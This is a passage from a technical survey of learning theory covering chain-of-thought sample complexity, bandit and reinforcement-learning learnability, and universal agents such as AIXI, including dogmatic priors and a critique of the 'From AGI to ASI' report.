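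When the learner sees all the tokens, Hanneke and colleagues removed the dependence on T entirely, at the price of a factor that can be exponential in d. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then reached the best possible order,

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

even if a single wrong token counts as complete failure. With more than two tokens, the DS dimension, which determines learnability with many labels, replaces d. Up to a constant factor, learning to produce a thousand correct tokens thus takes no more examples in the worst case than learning to produce one. However, Li's learner has to consider all the traces that rules in F could produce on the training prompts and on each new prompt, which is impractical.

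In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser obtain the same order for two tokens with a much simpler method. They draw several random samples from the training data, find a rule for each sample that reproduces all its traces, and choose each new token by a majority vote of the rules. For δ = 0.05, 16 rules are enough for 1,000 steps and 26 for a million. A single rule has to be right at every step, which Li proved can add a factor of log T. With a vote, individual rules can fail at some steps as long as most rules are right at each step.

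All these bounds assume that one rule in F produced all the training data. They also assume that each input has only one correct output, so they do not cover proving a theorem that has several valid proofs. Finally, they require F to have a finite VC dimension. Hanneke and colleagues describe a class with infinite VC dimension that needs no examples when T is even but cannot be learned, even from complete traces, when T is odd.

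Seeing the steps can also make learning computationally feasible. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that add up weighted values of the last d bits and output 1 if the total reaches a threshold. With complete traces, finding suitable weights is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. They prove that no method can learn these rules from final answers alone in polynomial time, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption follows from standard ones in cryptography, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption.

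They also construct a class that can imitate every Turing machine with up to S internal states. Such a machine follows a table with 3S entries, each with 6S possible values, so there are (6S)^(3S) tables. For S = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula for finite classes in the first section gives about 38,400 examples, however long the machine runs and whether or not the learner sees its steps. A learner that sees only the answers has to find a table that fits them all, but one that sees complete traces can read the entries directly from the data, because each step shows what the machine did in one situation.

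## Bandits and reinforcement learning from limited trials

In the settings discussed so far, the learner receives the same information whatever it predicts. When it sees only the results of its own actions, it can need a billion trials to learn even a class with a VC dimension of 1.

The simplest case is the *bandit problem*. The learner has a set of actions, and an unknown reward function f assigns an average reward f(a), usually between 0 and 1, to each action a. The learner knows only that f belongs to a class F. In each trial it chooses an action and sees the reward, either exactly or with random noise. After a fixed number of trials it must name an action whose average reward is within ε of the highest, with probability at least 1 − δ. F is learnable if, for every ε and δ, some number of trials is enough for every f in F.

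### One rewarded action

Suppose one of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The class of such reward functions has VC dimension 1, because no function in it gives a reward of 1 for two actions.

With labelled examples from a fixed source, the learner can predict 0 everywhere until it sees a 1, like the earlier learner that predicted "none". Again, 60 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, whatever K is.

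In the bandit problem, m failed trials rule out at most m actions, after which the learner can guess one of the rest. If the rewarded action is equally likely to be any of the K actions, the learner succeeds with probability at most (m + 1)/K. With 1,000 actions, a 95% chance of success takes 949 trials, and with a million actions it takes 949,999.

A learner can predict the rewards of most actions correctly without being able to find a rewarding action. If only one action in 1,000 gives a reward, predicting 0 for every action is right for the other 999 but doesn't help the learner find that one.

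### A tree with one rewarded leaf

Now suppose each trial consists of H choices with A options each, and only one of the A^H possible sequences earns a reward of 1 at the end. The choices form a tree in which every sequence leads to its own leaf. Each leaf counts as one action in a bandit problem with K = A^H actions.

For A = 2 and H = 30 there are 1,073,741,824 leaves, and reaching a 95% chance of success takes about 1.02 billion trials. At one trial per second, that is 32 years, and each additional step doubles the time.

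The tree would be easy if the environment signalled after every choice whether it was correct. Each failed trial would then reveal at least one more correct choice, so 30 trials would be enough. A single demonstration of the rewarded sequence would also be enough.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

For exact rewards of 0 or 1, Hanneke and Yang (2023), in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, found a number that does the job of the VC dimension. Suppose the learner draws an action at random from a distribution p. For each reward function, it has some chance of hitting a rewarded action. The *maximin volume* v is the lowest of these chances when p is as favourable as possible:

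v = max over p of min over f of P(f(a) = 1)

where a is drawn from p, and f ranges over the functions in F that pay anything at all. The class is learnable exactly when v is above 0. The number of trials needed for a failure probability of at most δ lies between

(1 − δ)/v − 1 and ln(1/δ)/v − 1

with ln(1/δ)/v rounded up. For one rewarded action among 1,000, v is 1/1,000 and the lower bound is the 949 calculated above. If every function in F pays on at least half of a finite set of actions, v is at least 1/2, and five trials are enough for 95% confidence.

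The VC dimension gives no guidance here, as these cases show.

| Which actions pay | VC dimension | Trials for 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 | 1 | 949 |
| One of 2^30 leaves | 1 | about 1.02 billion |
| One of infinitely many | 1 | no finite number |
| All numbers from 0 to 1 except finitely many | infinite | 0 |

In the last case, a number drawn uniformly at random yields a reward with probability 1, so the learner needs no trials. A deterministic learner cannot learn this class, because the exceptions may include every number it tries as well as the one it finally chooses.

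### When one reward reveals another

Rewards with more possible values can carry information about actions the learner has not tried. Suppose each action is a unit vector x in d-dimensional space, and its reward is the dot product w·x, where w is an unknown unit vector. The rewards then range from −1 to 1. Without noise, d trials with linearly independent actions determine w and therefore the best action, even though there are infinitely many actions.

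A weaker assumption is that the rewards of two actions differ by at most the distance between them. The learner then has to search the whole space at a spacing of about ε, which takes roughly (1/ε)^d trials in d dimensions. For ε = 0.1, this is 100 trials in two dimensions and ten billion in ten.

One might hope for a single measure that covers all such classes. Hanneke and Yang proved that for one class, whose actions are the real numbers, the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether a learner exists. They translate the earlier problem of finding a finite set with high probability under an unknown distribution P, whose learnability depends on the sizes of infinite sets. For each P, their reward functions cover two groups of actions:

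- An action in one group stands for a finite set, and its reward rises with the probability of that set. Naming the best action thus solves the original problem.
- The rewards in the other group encode points. Trying a random action from this group has nearly the same effect as drawing a point from P.

A learner for the original problem therefore gives a bandit learner. The converse is harder because a bandit learner may try actions from the first group, whose exact rewards cannot be reproduced from a sample from P. Hanneke and Yang show how to suppress the information in these rewards. They then use the bandit learner to reconstruct, from only some of the sample's points, a finite set that contains the whole sample, which is enough to solve the original problem.

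The same classes are learnable whether the goal is to name a good action or to keep regret low. But one method may not be best for both goals. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* describes classes in which finding the best action quickly requires many trials of actions that are informative but yield little reward.

### Why no dimension of finite character works

In the same paper, Brukhim and colleagues give a short proof that no dimension of finite character determines which bandit classes are learnable. The proof makes no assumption about the sizes of infinite sets.

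1. Take any proposed dimension of this kind and a class for which it is at least d. Some finite set of actions, together with the patterns of reward that the class produces on it, establishes this.
2. Choose an action a₀ outside the set. Change every reward function at a₀, so that the reward there is a code for the function's best action.
3. Two trials are now enough. The first reads the code at a₀, and the second tests the action it names, which is the best unless a₀ itself pays more.
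4. The patterns on the original set have not changed, so the dimension is still at least d.

So a class can have as large a dimension as we like and still need only two trials. This holds even for finite classes, provided there are enough possible rewards to encode every action.

Two trials can still require an enormous amount of computation. In another class from the same paper, the reward of one action encodes a logical formula with n variables. The first assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula is also an action, and its reward encodes the best action. A learner with unlimited time needs only two trials. Brukhim and colleagues prove that no learner can find the best action in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider false. The difficulty is in choosing which action to try, since finding a reward function that fits the data is easy for this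 class.

### What noise changes

Codes of this kind depend on exact rewards. For example, the problem with one rewarded action among 1,000 can be solved in one trial if we add an extra action whose reward is i/2,000 when action i is the rewarded one. A reward of 0.2085 from the extra action shows that action 417 is the rewarded one.

With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, reading the code with 95% confidence takes about 61 million trials, because neighbouring codes differ by only 0.0005. It is much quicker to ignore the code and try each of the 1,000 actions 31 times. If the standard deviation were 0.0001, a single trial would still give the right code almost 99% of the time. Brukhim and colleagues describe a class with infinitely many actions that needs one trial without noise but is not learnable with normally distributed noise of any size.

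In 2024 Hanneke and Wang found the exact condition for learnability when the learner must cope with every kind of noise that keeps rewards between 0 and 1. An average reward of 0.7 may then mean 0.7 every time, or 1 in 70% of the trials and 0 in the others. Their condition generalizes the maximin volume:

v(α) = max over p of min over f of P(f(a) is within α of the best reward)

A class is learnable exactly when v(α) > 0 for every α > 0. In that case, the learner can draw about ln(1/δ)/v(α) actions from p, which will probably include a nearly optimal one, and try each often enough to compare them.

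*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) contains a version of the following proof of the converse. Suppose all rewards are 0 or 1, and a learner finds an action within α of the best in T trials with probability at least 1/2. Now suppose the learner sees fair coin tosses instead of the rewards. Each toss matches the true reward with probability 1/2, so all T match with probability 2^(−T). For every f in the class, the action the learner names after seeing only coin tosses is therefore within α of the best with probability at least 2^(−T)/2. Hence v(α) is at least 2^(−T−1).

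This leaves a wide range for the number of trials, from about ln(1/v) to about 1/v, ignoring the dependence on ε and logarithmic factors. Finding one rewarded action among K takes a number of trials near the upper end. For linear rewards in 20 dimensions, a random direction comes within 0.1 of the best reward only about once in 70 million draws, but *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimal number of trials as order d²/ε², which is 40,000 for d = 20 and ε = 0.1. The paper also characterizes bandit learnability by a related quantity, the fractional covering number, with a similar gap between the upper and lower bounds.

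Noise explains why Hanneke and Wang's condition is compatible with the undecidable class, which relies on exact real-valued rewards, but not why the condition is compatible with the theorem about dimensions. If a₀ in the construction above had a reward of 1 under every function instead of a code, the best action would be obvious with or without noise, but the patterns on the other actions would still give a large dimension. Dimensions of finite character therefore fail for noisy bandits too. The volume v(α) avoids this problem because it takes every action into account, and it rises to 1 when an action like a₀ is available.

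For some other problems with limited feedback, a dimension is enough to determine which classes are learnable. *Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (2023) proves that a variant of the Littlestone dimension does this when an online learner chooses among many labels, even infinitely many, and finds out only whether its choice was right.

### Rewards that change

In an adversarial bandit problem, an opponent picks a reward function from F in every round. The learner tries to keep its regret low relative to the best fixed action in hindsight. With K actions and T rounds, a version of exponential weights that estimates the rewards of untried actions has regret of at most about

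2√(2KT ln K)

For 1,024 actions and a million rounds, this bound is about 238,000. The corresponding bound was 1,862 when the learner could see how all 1,024 experts did in every round.

With infinitely many actions, learnability depends on the average of the opponent's functions, because the best fixed action is the one that does best under that average. Hanneke and Wang prove in their 2026 paper that F is learnable exactly when v(α), calculated for all averages of functions in F, is positive for every α between 0 and 1.

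This condition is stricter than the one for a fixed reward function. Suppose the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, and each function in F gives a reward of 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. If the function stays the same, a random action earns the reward with probability 1/2, so learning is easy. But an opponent can switch at random between two functions whose rewarded halves share only one point. That point always earns the reward, while every other action earns it half the time, and the learner has no practical way to find that point.

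The same condition applies when the opponent can react to the learner's past actions. The learner then needs a finite collection of distributions and treats each one as a single action. The proof bounds the size of this collection, but the bound can exceed 10^1000 for ordinary values, so the result shows only that learning is possible.

### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* adds states to the bandit problem. At each step the learner sees the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the step number, the current state and the action. An episode lasts H steps, and the next one starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. (The next section drops this assumption.)

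With S states and A actions, finding a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best takes on the order of

SAH³ / ε²

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, credits Zhang and colleagues with confirming that this rate is the best possible in the worst case. For 100 states, two actions, 30 steps and ε = 3, or a tenth of the highest possible total, the formula gives 600,000 episodes before constants.

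The tree does not contradict this bound, because it has more than two billion states. Practical problems can have far more. If the state is a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image, there are 2^400 possibilities, and a learner may never see the same one twice. It therefore needs some assumption about how the states are related.

### Linear structure

One such assumption is that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. For this case, Steier reports a bound of order d³H⁴/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states. With ten features and the other numbers as before, the formula gives 90 million episodes, which is larger than the general bound unless there are more than about 15,000 states.

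A weaker assumption concerns only the optimal values, meaning the expected total reward after an action if all later choices are optimal. In the tree, this value is 1 for choices on the path to the rewarded leaf and 0 for all others. Each choice in the tree can have its own random list of 8,400 plus and minus signs as features. Two such lists almost always agree in about half their places, and substantial deviations are so unlikely that some assignment of lists makes the optimal values at each step linear in the features to within 0.1, whichever leaf is rewarded. But the features contain no information about which leaf that is, so the learner still needs about a billion trials.

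In 2021 Weisz and colleagues, and separately Wang and colleagues, proved that the number of trials can grow exponentially even without the small error, when the optimal values are exactly linear. Weisz and colleagues' result holds even for a learner that can test any action in any state on demand. The bound of order d³H⁴/ε² therefore requires the assumption about transitions, because knowing the form of the optimal values is not enough.

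Researchers have also found broader sufficient conditions for learning. Several concern the Bellman error, the mismatch between the value a candidate function predicts now and the reward plus the value it predicts one step later. If these errors can vary in only a few independent ways, the learner can rule out wrong candidates after exploring with relatively few policies. The *Bellman rank* is the number of these ways. Steier describes a generalization of it, the Bellman-Eluder dimension, as the broadest sufficient condition of this type.

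### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster and colleagues proposed a measure in 2021 that covers both bandits and Markov decision processes. A model M now specifies what the learner observes after each decision, and a decision may be a whole policy. The *decision-estimation coefficient* compares the models in a class with a reference model:

min over p of max over M of (expected lost reward under M)

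The learner draws its decision from p. The maximum covers only models that are hard to tell apart from the reference, meaning that the average squared distance between their observations and the reference's is at most ε² when decisions come from p. A large coefficient means that every way of choosing decisions risks a large loss under some model that the observations do not rule out.

Suppose one of K actions is rewarded, and take as the reference a model in which none is. Any distribution p over the actions gives some action a probability of at most 1/K. The model in which that action is rewarded differs from the reference only when the learner tries it, so the average distance between the two models is at most 1/K, but the expected loss is nearly 1. T trials cannot reliably distinguish models whose average distance is less than about 1/T, so the learner needs on the order of K trials, as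 before.

According to Chen and colleagues, the coefficient gives a lower bound on the number of trials, and multiplying this bound by a measure of how hard the model is to estimate gives an upper bound. For example, for linear rewards with d = 20 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is of order d/ε², or 2,000, while the true order is 40,000. Chen and colleagues close this gap, up to polynomial factors, when the class contains every mixture of its models.

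Hanneke and Yang point out that the 2021 version fails worse when only one of infinitely many actions is rewarded and there is no noise. Its lower bound on regret stays below 1 and its upper bound is infinite, while the true regret grows in proportion to time. The lower bound is so weak because that version took the reference model from the class itself. Trying the one action rewarded under the reference model immediately distinguishes that model from every other model in the class.

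### Finding the best policy in a class

All these conditions assume something about the environment. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Gene Li (2025) asks how much a learner can achieve without such assumptions if it only has to come within ε of the best policy in a given class Π. As in agnostic classification, the best policy in Π may be far from optimal.

Supervised learning with a finite class of N rules takes on the order of ln(N)/ε² examples. If Π contains one policy for each leaf of the tree, ln N is only 20.8, but finding the best policy takes a billion trials. The tree requires so many more because each episode tests only one policy, while a labelled example tests every rule in the class at once.

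The answer depends on how the learner can interact with the environment. Li shows that when the learner can restart a simulator from any state, or only from states it has already visited, the worst-case number of samples depends on the *spanning capacity* of Π. This is roughly the largest number of different state-action pairs that the policies in Π can reach at a single step of a deterministic environment. The class with one policy per leaf has a spanning capacity of 2^30.

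An infinite class can have a small spanning capacity. For example, suppose each policy in Π chooses action 1 in one state and action 0 in all others. In an environment without randomness, each policy can leave the path of constant 0s at most once, so together the policies reach at most 31 different state-action pairs at step 30. For infinite classes, Li's bounds also involve the Natarajan dimension.

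These are worst-case results, but Li proves that learning can also be hard in favourable environments. In some environments where a single distribution of states covers everything that the policies in Π visit, any policy learner needs a number of samples that grows with the spanning capacity, and therefore exponentially with H. Methods that start from a class of candidate value functions can use such coverage, but they assume more about the environment.

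Without a simulator, the learner must start every episode from the beginning. A small spanning capacity is still necessary, but Li shows that it is no longer sufficient. Learning with a reasonable number of episodes becomes possible again if Π also has the "sunflower property". The exact number of episodes a given class requires in this setting is an open problem.

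## Agents for every computable environment

In the previous section, each episode ended after H steps, so a bad choice could spoil at most one episode. In the most general setting, the agent acts forever without a reset, and the environment can be any whose probabilities for the next observation and reward can be computed by a program from the entire history. These probabilities may depend on an action the agent took a million steps ago, and the agent may never meet the same situation twice. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot, whose conversation with a person never returns to the same state.

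The total reward over an endless life can be infinite, so the theory discounts later rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ below 1, the value of a policy is the expected value of

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

which also lies between 0 and 1. The examples below use γ = 0.99 unless they give another figure. The next 300 rewards then carry 95% of the weight, so the agent effectively looks about 300 steps ahead.

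### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. If V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν, its score is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν) over all environments ν

As before, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because one environment always gives a reward of 1 ("heaven") and another always gives 0 ("hell"), whatever the agent does.

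AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the policy with the highest score. It starts with the weights 2^(−K(ν)) and, after each step, multiplies the weight of every environment by the probability which that environment gave to the latest observation and reward. Let w(ν) be the current weight and V(π, ν) the value from now on. AIXI takes the first action of the policy π that maximizes

the sum of w(ν) V(π, ν) over all environments ν

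AIXI predicts with Solomonoff's method and uses the predictions to plan. Like that method, it is not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that computable policies can still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing its first actions in a table and doing anything afterwards. For a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a table covering 459 steps comes within 0.01. But even if the agent could receive only two possible signals per step, the table would need about 2^459 entries, and no general procedure can calculate them.

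*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the simplicity-weighted prior. Other agents can still get a higher reward in some environments.

A small example shows the difference. An agent has 101 buttons. Button 1 always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the other 100 always gives 1, and the rest give 0. The agent assigns equal weight to the 100 possible environments. If it tries the other buttons one by one until it finds the best, its average value is about 0.63, because it gets no reward during the search. The policy with the highest average value presses button 1 forever. Its value is 0.99 in every environment, which is always below the best possible, and it never learns which button is best because it never tries the others. Sunehag and Hutter (2012),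 in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, note that such failures can occur even when the class is finite, the environments are deterministic and every prior weight is positive.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A sequence predictor sees the correct symbol whatever it predicted, and its mistakes do not change what comes next. This is why the total error of Solomonoff's predictor can be finite on every computable source. AIXI has a similar guarantee only for the actions it takes. According to Leike and Hutter, its estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the true value, but its estimates for actions it does not take can remain wrong forever.

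Some mistakes are also permanent. Suppose an agent starts in front of two doors. In environment A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. In both environments, the agent cannot go back through the door it chose.

| First action | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Left with probability p | p | 1 − p |

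No agent can guarantee an expected value above 1/2 in both environments, because it learns which one it is in too late to use the information. A predictor that had to name the better door in every round would make at most one mistake, since it would learn from the first answer which environment it was in.

Dropping the deadline does not make a universal guarantee possible here, although it did for binary classification. However large T is, the agent's expected total reward after T steps is at least T/2 below the best possible in one of the two environments. More computing power would not help either, since both environments are trivial to compute.

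### Optimal from here on

Theorists have therefore looked for a standard that an agent can meet in every computable environment. *Asymptotic optimality* compares the agent's value from now on with the highest value that any policy could achieve from now on, given everything that has already happened. The gap between the two has to vanish as time passes, in one of three senses:

| Version | What must go to zero | Serious mistakes it allows |
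|---|---|---|
| Strong | the gap itself, with probability 1 | finitely many |
| Weak | the gap averaged over the agent's life so far, with probability 1 | infinitely many, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |
| In mean | the expected gap at each step | infinitely many, if they become ever less likely |

Strong optimality implies the other two. Neither of the others implies the other in general.

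Because the agent's policy is compared with the best one "given everything that has already happened", the gap between them is zero once the agent is behind the wrong door, where every policy has a value of 0. Every agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in the two-door problem, including one that always picks the wrong door. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point this out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* and consider it unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

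The standard can even force an agent into a trap. Suppose the agent earns 1/2 per step as long as it leaves a certain door closed. Behind the door is heaven in one environment and hell in another. In the first environment, the gap stays at 1/2 until the agent opens the door, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually open it. The two environments look identical until then, so the agent also opens the door in the second and earns nothing afterward. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that their standard makes an agent try every trap, since any of them could hide a large reward. AIXI would open the door only if it gave heaven enough weight, which seems reasonable.

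### What deterministic agents can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for every computable discount function, no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

1. Let one button, "up", always pay 1/2, and let another, "down", pay nothing. Pressing "down" 28 times in a row gives up about a quarter of the value. A strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often, so there is a step T after which it never does it again.
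2. Now change the environment so that 28 consecutive presses of "down" after step T unlock a reward of 1 for each further press. A program can compute this environment, because T is just a number.
3. The agent sees the same rewards as before and therefore acts as before. Its value never exceeds 1/2, but the value of pressing "down" from now on is 0.99^28, or about 0.75. The gap never closes.

A computable deterministic agent cannot even be weakly optimal. It fails in the environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the agent would choose. This adapts Putnam's argument, in which each bit of a stream is the opposite of the one the learner predicts, by using rewards in place of predictions.

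If the agent need not be computable, weak optimality is possible under the discounting used here. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. With probability 1/k at step k, it also starts a burst of random actions that lasts about log k steps. It explores for only about 100 of the first million steps, so exploration has almost no effect on its average performance. The bursts never stop, and each has some chance of revealing an error in the agent's model.

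If the agent had to find the 28 presses of "down" by chance, the typical wait would be a number of steps more than 10,000 digits long.

The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter describe a discount function under which an agent of age t puts half of its total weight on rewards after age 2t. To check whether a long series of poor actions pays off, the agent must explore for a time proportional to its age, which uses up a fixed share of its life each time. No deterministic agent, computable or not, is even weakly optimal under this discount function.

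Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau refuted this by showing that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring.

### Agents that randomize

*Thompson sampling* is a simple way to keep exploring. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment until it has covered most of its horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class of environments that contains the true one. The result holds even if the environments are stochastic and the agent can never return to an earlier state.

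The agent is not strongly optimal. In the counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while a detour gives none but might become the better choice at some unknown future step. However often the detour has failed, environments in which it succeeds later still fit the data, so the agent keeps sampling them and takes the detour infinitely often. For γ = 0.9, each failed attempt puts the agent's value at least 0.045 below the optimum. The attempts become ever less likely, so the agent is still optimal in mean.

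Leike and colleagues left open whether any randomizing agent could be strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues showed that one can be, provided it does not become ever more farsighted. Their agent considers exploratory plans of every length and takes a step of a given plan with probability proportional to the information it expects the plan to yield, up to a cap. Because the prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, the probability of exploring goes to zero. Exploration can still continue forever, just as an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t does so infinitely often. The proof about the "down" button fails for this agent because there is no step T after which it is certain never to press "down" 28 times in a row.

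The table summarizes what is possible in all deterministic computable environments with a fixed discount factor.

| Kind of agent | Strong | Weak | In mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic and computable | no | no | no |
| Deterministic, not necessarily computable | no | yes | no |
| Randomizing, not necessarily computable | yes | yes | yes |

Whether a program with access to random numbers can be weakly optimal was an open question for Lattimore and Hutter, who thought it unlikely.

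### When mistakes can be repaired

Regret is a stricter test, because it counts everything the agent has lost since the beginning. In the two-door problem, regret grows in proportion to time in at least one environment. Leike and colleagues identify a condition that prevents this, called *recoverability*. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy up to step t and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t onward goes to zero as t grows.

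In a recoverable environment, if an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean and its horizon grows more slowly than time, then its regret also grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step goes to zero. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

With a fixed discount factor, recoverability is a very strong condition. Suppose an agent can always get back from the worst state in 50 steps, during which it earns nothing. For γ = 0.99, it loses 39% of the value whenever this happens. The loss never shrinks, so the environment does not count as recoverable. If the horizon grows roughly with the square root of the agent's age, as under another discount function in the paper, the agent loses only about 2.5% over the same 50 steps at step one million.

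Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. An agent that presses a worthless button at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the best button at all others, makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps. But at each of those mistakes its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value, so the gap never converges to zero.

### A prior that forbids exploration

In Solomonoff's method, the choice of universal machine changes the error bound only by a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, even a bad one, they construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as its expected value under that prior exceeds some small ε.

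Take the policy "always press the button that pays 0.2", and let ε = 0.1.

1. Add a threatening environment to the prior. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly as the original prior predicts. After any other action, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. Give the threat a weight of 0.5 and the original prior a weight of 0.05. Every computable environment still has a positive weight.
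3. While the agent obeys, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights. The agent always considers the threat ten times as likely as everything else.
4. A different action would therefore bring a reward of 0 forever with probability 10/11. Its value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, which is less than the 0.2 the agent expects from obeying.

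The agent never tries another button, even if one of them would give a reward of 1. The same change to the prior would increase a predictor's total log loss by at most log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 bits.

Leike and Hutter call this the "dogmatic prior". Under such a prior, AIXI can get stuck predicting only every third bit correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. They add that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward, because later punishment then doesn't affect its choices. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

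The Legg–Hutter score has the same problem because it uses the same weights. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure built on another. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, gets nearly the highest score on a measure built on some machine.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, so it does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. If another policy does better than policy π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then leads to heaven if the agent acts as π would, and to hell otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well in every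 environment.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of universal Turing machine. The proofs support this, but they show only that bad machines exist, and nobody would choose the machine that produces the dogmatic prior by accident.

### Replies and repairs

One reply is to allow only natural machines. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that a short program translate in each direction between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but the reference machine must still be chosen. The requirement also does little to exclude dogmatic priors, since a simple policy such as "do nothing" takes few bits to build in. Markus Müller tried to derive natural machines from how easily machines simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist.

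Another repair is to add exploration, as Thompson sampling does. Lattimore's agent BayesExp plans as AIXI does, except in phases when it seeks as much information as possible. It is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever machine defines its prior, but it takes actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. Dependence on the prior and exposure to traps are thus hard to avoid together, because an agent that eventually tests everything will also try actions that do irreversible harm, while one that relies on its prior may never try an action that leads to lasting high reward.

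Optimistic agents work for smaller classes of environments. Such an agent acts as if the most favourable environment that fits its data were the true one. In the example with 101 buttons, it would try the unknown buttons one after another and find the best within 100 presses. Sunehag and Hutter prove that agents of this type are asymptotically optimal in any finite class, and extend the result to compact classes, which can be infinite. These guarantees do not cover the class of all computable environments.

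Lattimore and Hutter question how much the impossibility for computable agents matters. The environment that defeats an agent is about as complex as the agent and has to be designed to defeat it, and the world in general does not seem to be designed that way. They see an exception where the environment contains another learner, because the two could then try to outdo each other without limit. They also note that their weakly optimal agent becomes computable, given random numbers, for large classes of environments that a program can list, such as the class of deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards.

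AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it cannot represent a world that contains a second AIXI, or one in which it is itself part of the environment. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues addressed both problems in 2025 with an embedded, multi-agent version whose class of environments includes other universal agents. These problems are separate from traps and the choice of prior.

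### What *From AGI to ASI* claims

Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score to describe a continuum of machine intelligence, though not literally to measure systems. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AIXI is the end of the continuum, which increasingly intelligent machines can approach but none can reach. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network's design and training method rather than with a trained network. A specialized method may beat AIXI on any particular set of tests, but AIXI must eventually outperform it as the tests come to cover all computable tasks.

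They combine the argument that large trained models approximate Solomonoff's predictor with other work suggesting that this predictor could do most of what AIXI does. They argue that the present approach, with planning added, could perhaps reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers". But they call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive", and mention continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models.

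The report acknowledges several shortcomings of the framework. Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, and simple approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation to keep improving at a steady rate. The theory has not been the main source of progress in AI. Average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong goal for a system that has to be useful in the actual world.

Genewein and colleagues write that many consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. This understates the problem for agents, because under a dogmatic prior, a difference of a few bits can determine what AIXI does for the rest of its life. They suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which would replace an arbitrary prior with one learned from the actual world. That seems the most practical answer to a bad prior, but it works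 only to the extent that the data show what the agent's own actions would lead to. They also warn, citing Ortega and colleagues, that watching others act can be insufficient for learning to make decisions.

Genewein and colleagues also describe AIXI as solving the problem of exploration automatically, since it explores whenever it expects the information to lead to more reward. That is correct by AIXI's own estimate, but the estimate depends on its prior, which can be wrong in ways that AIXI never discovers. Genewein and colleagues do not include irreversible mistakes in their list of AIXI's shortcomings.

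## The claim that learning human-like behaviour is computationally intractable

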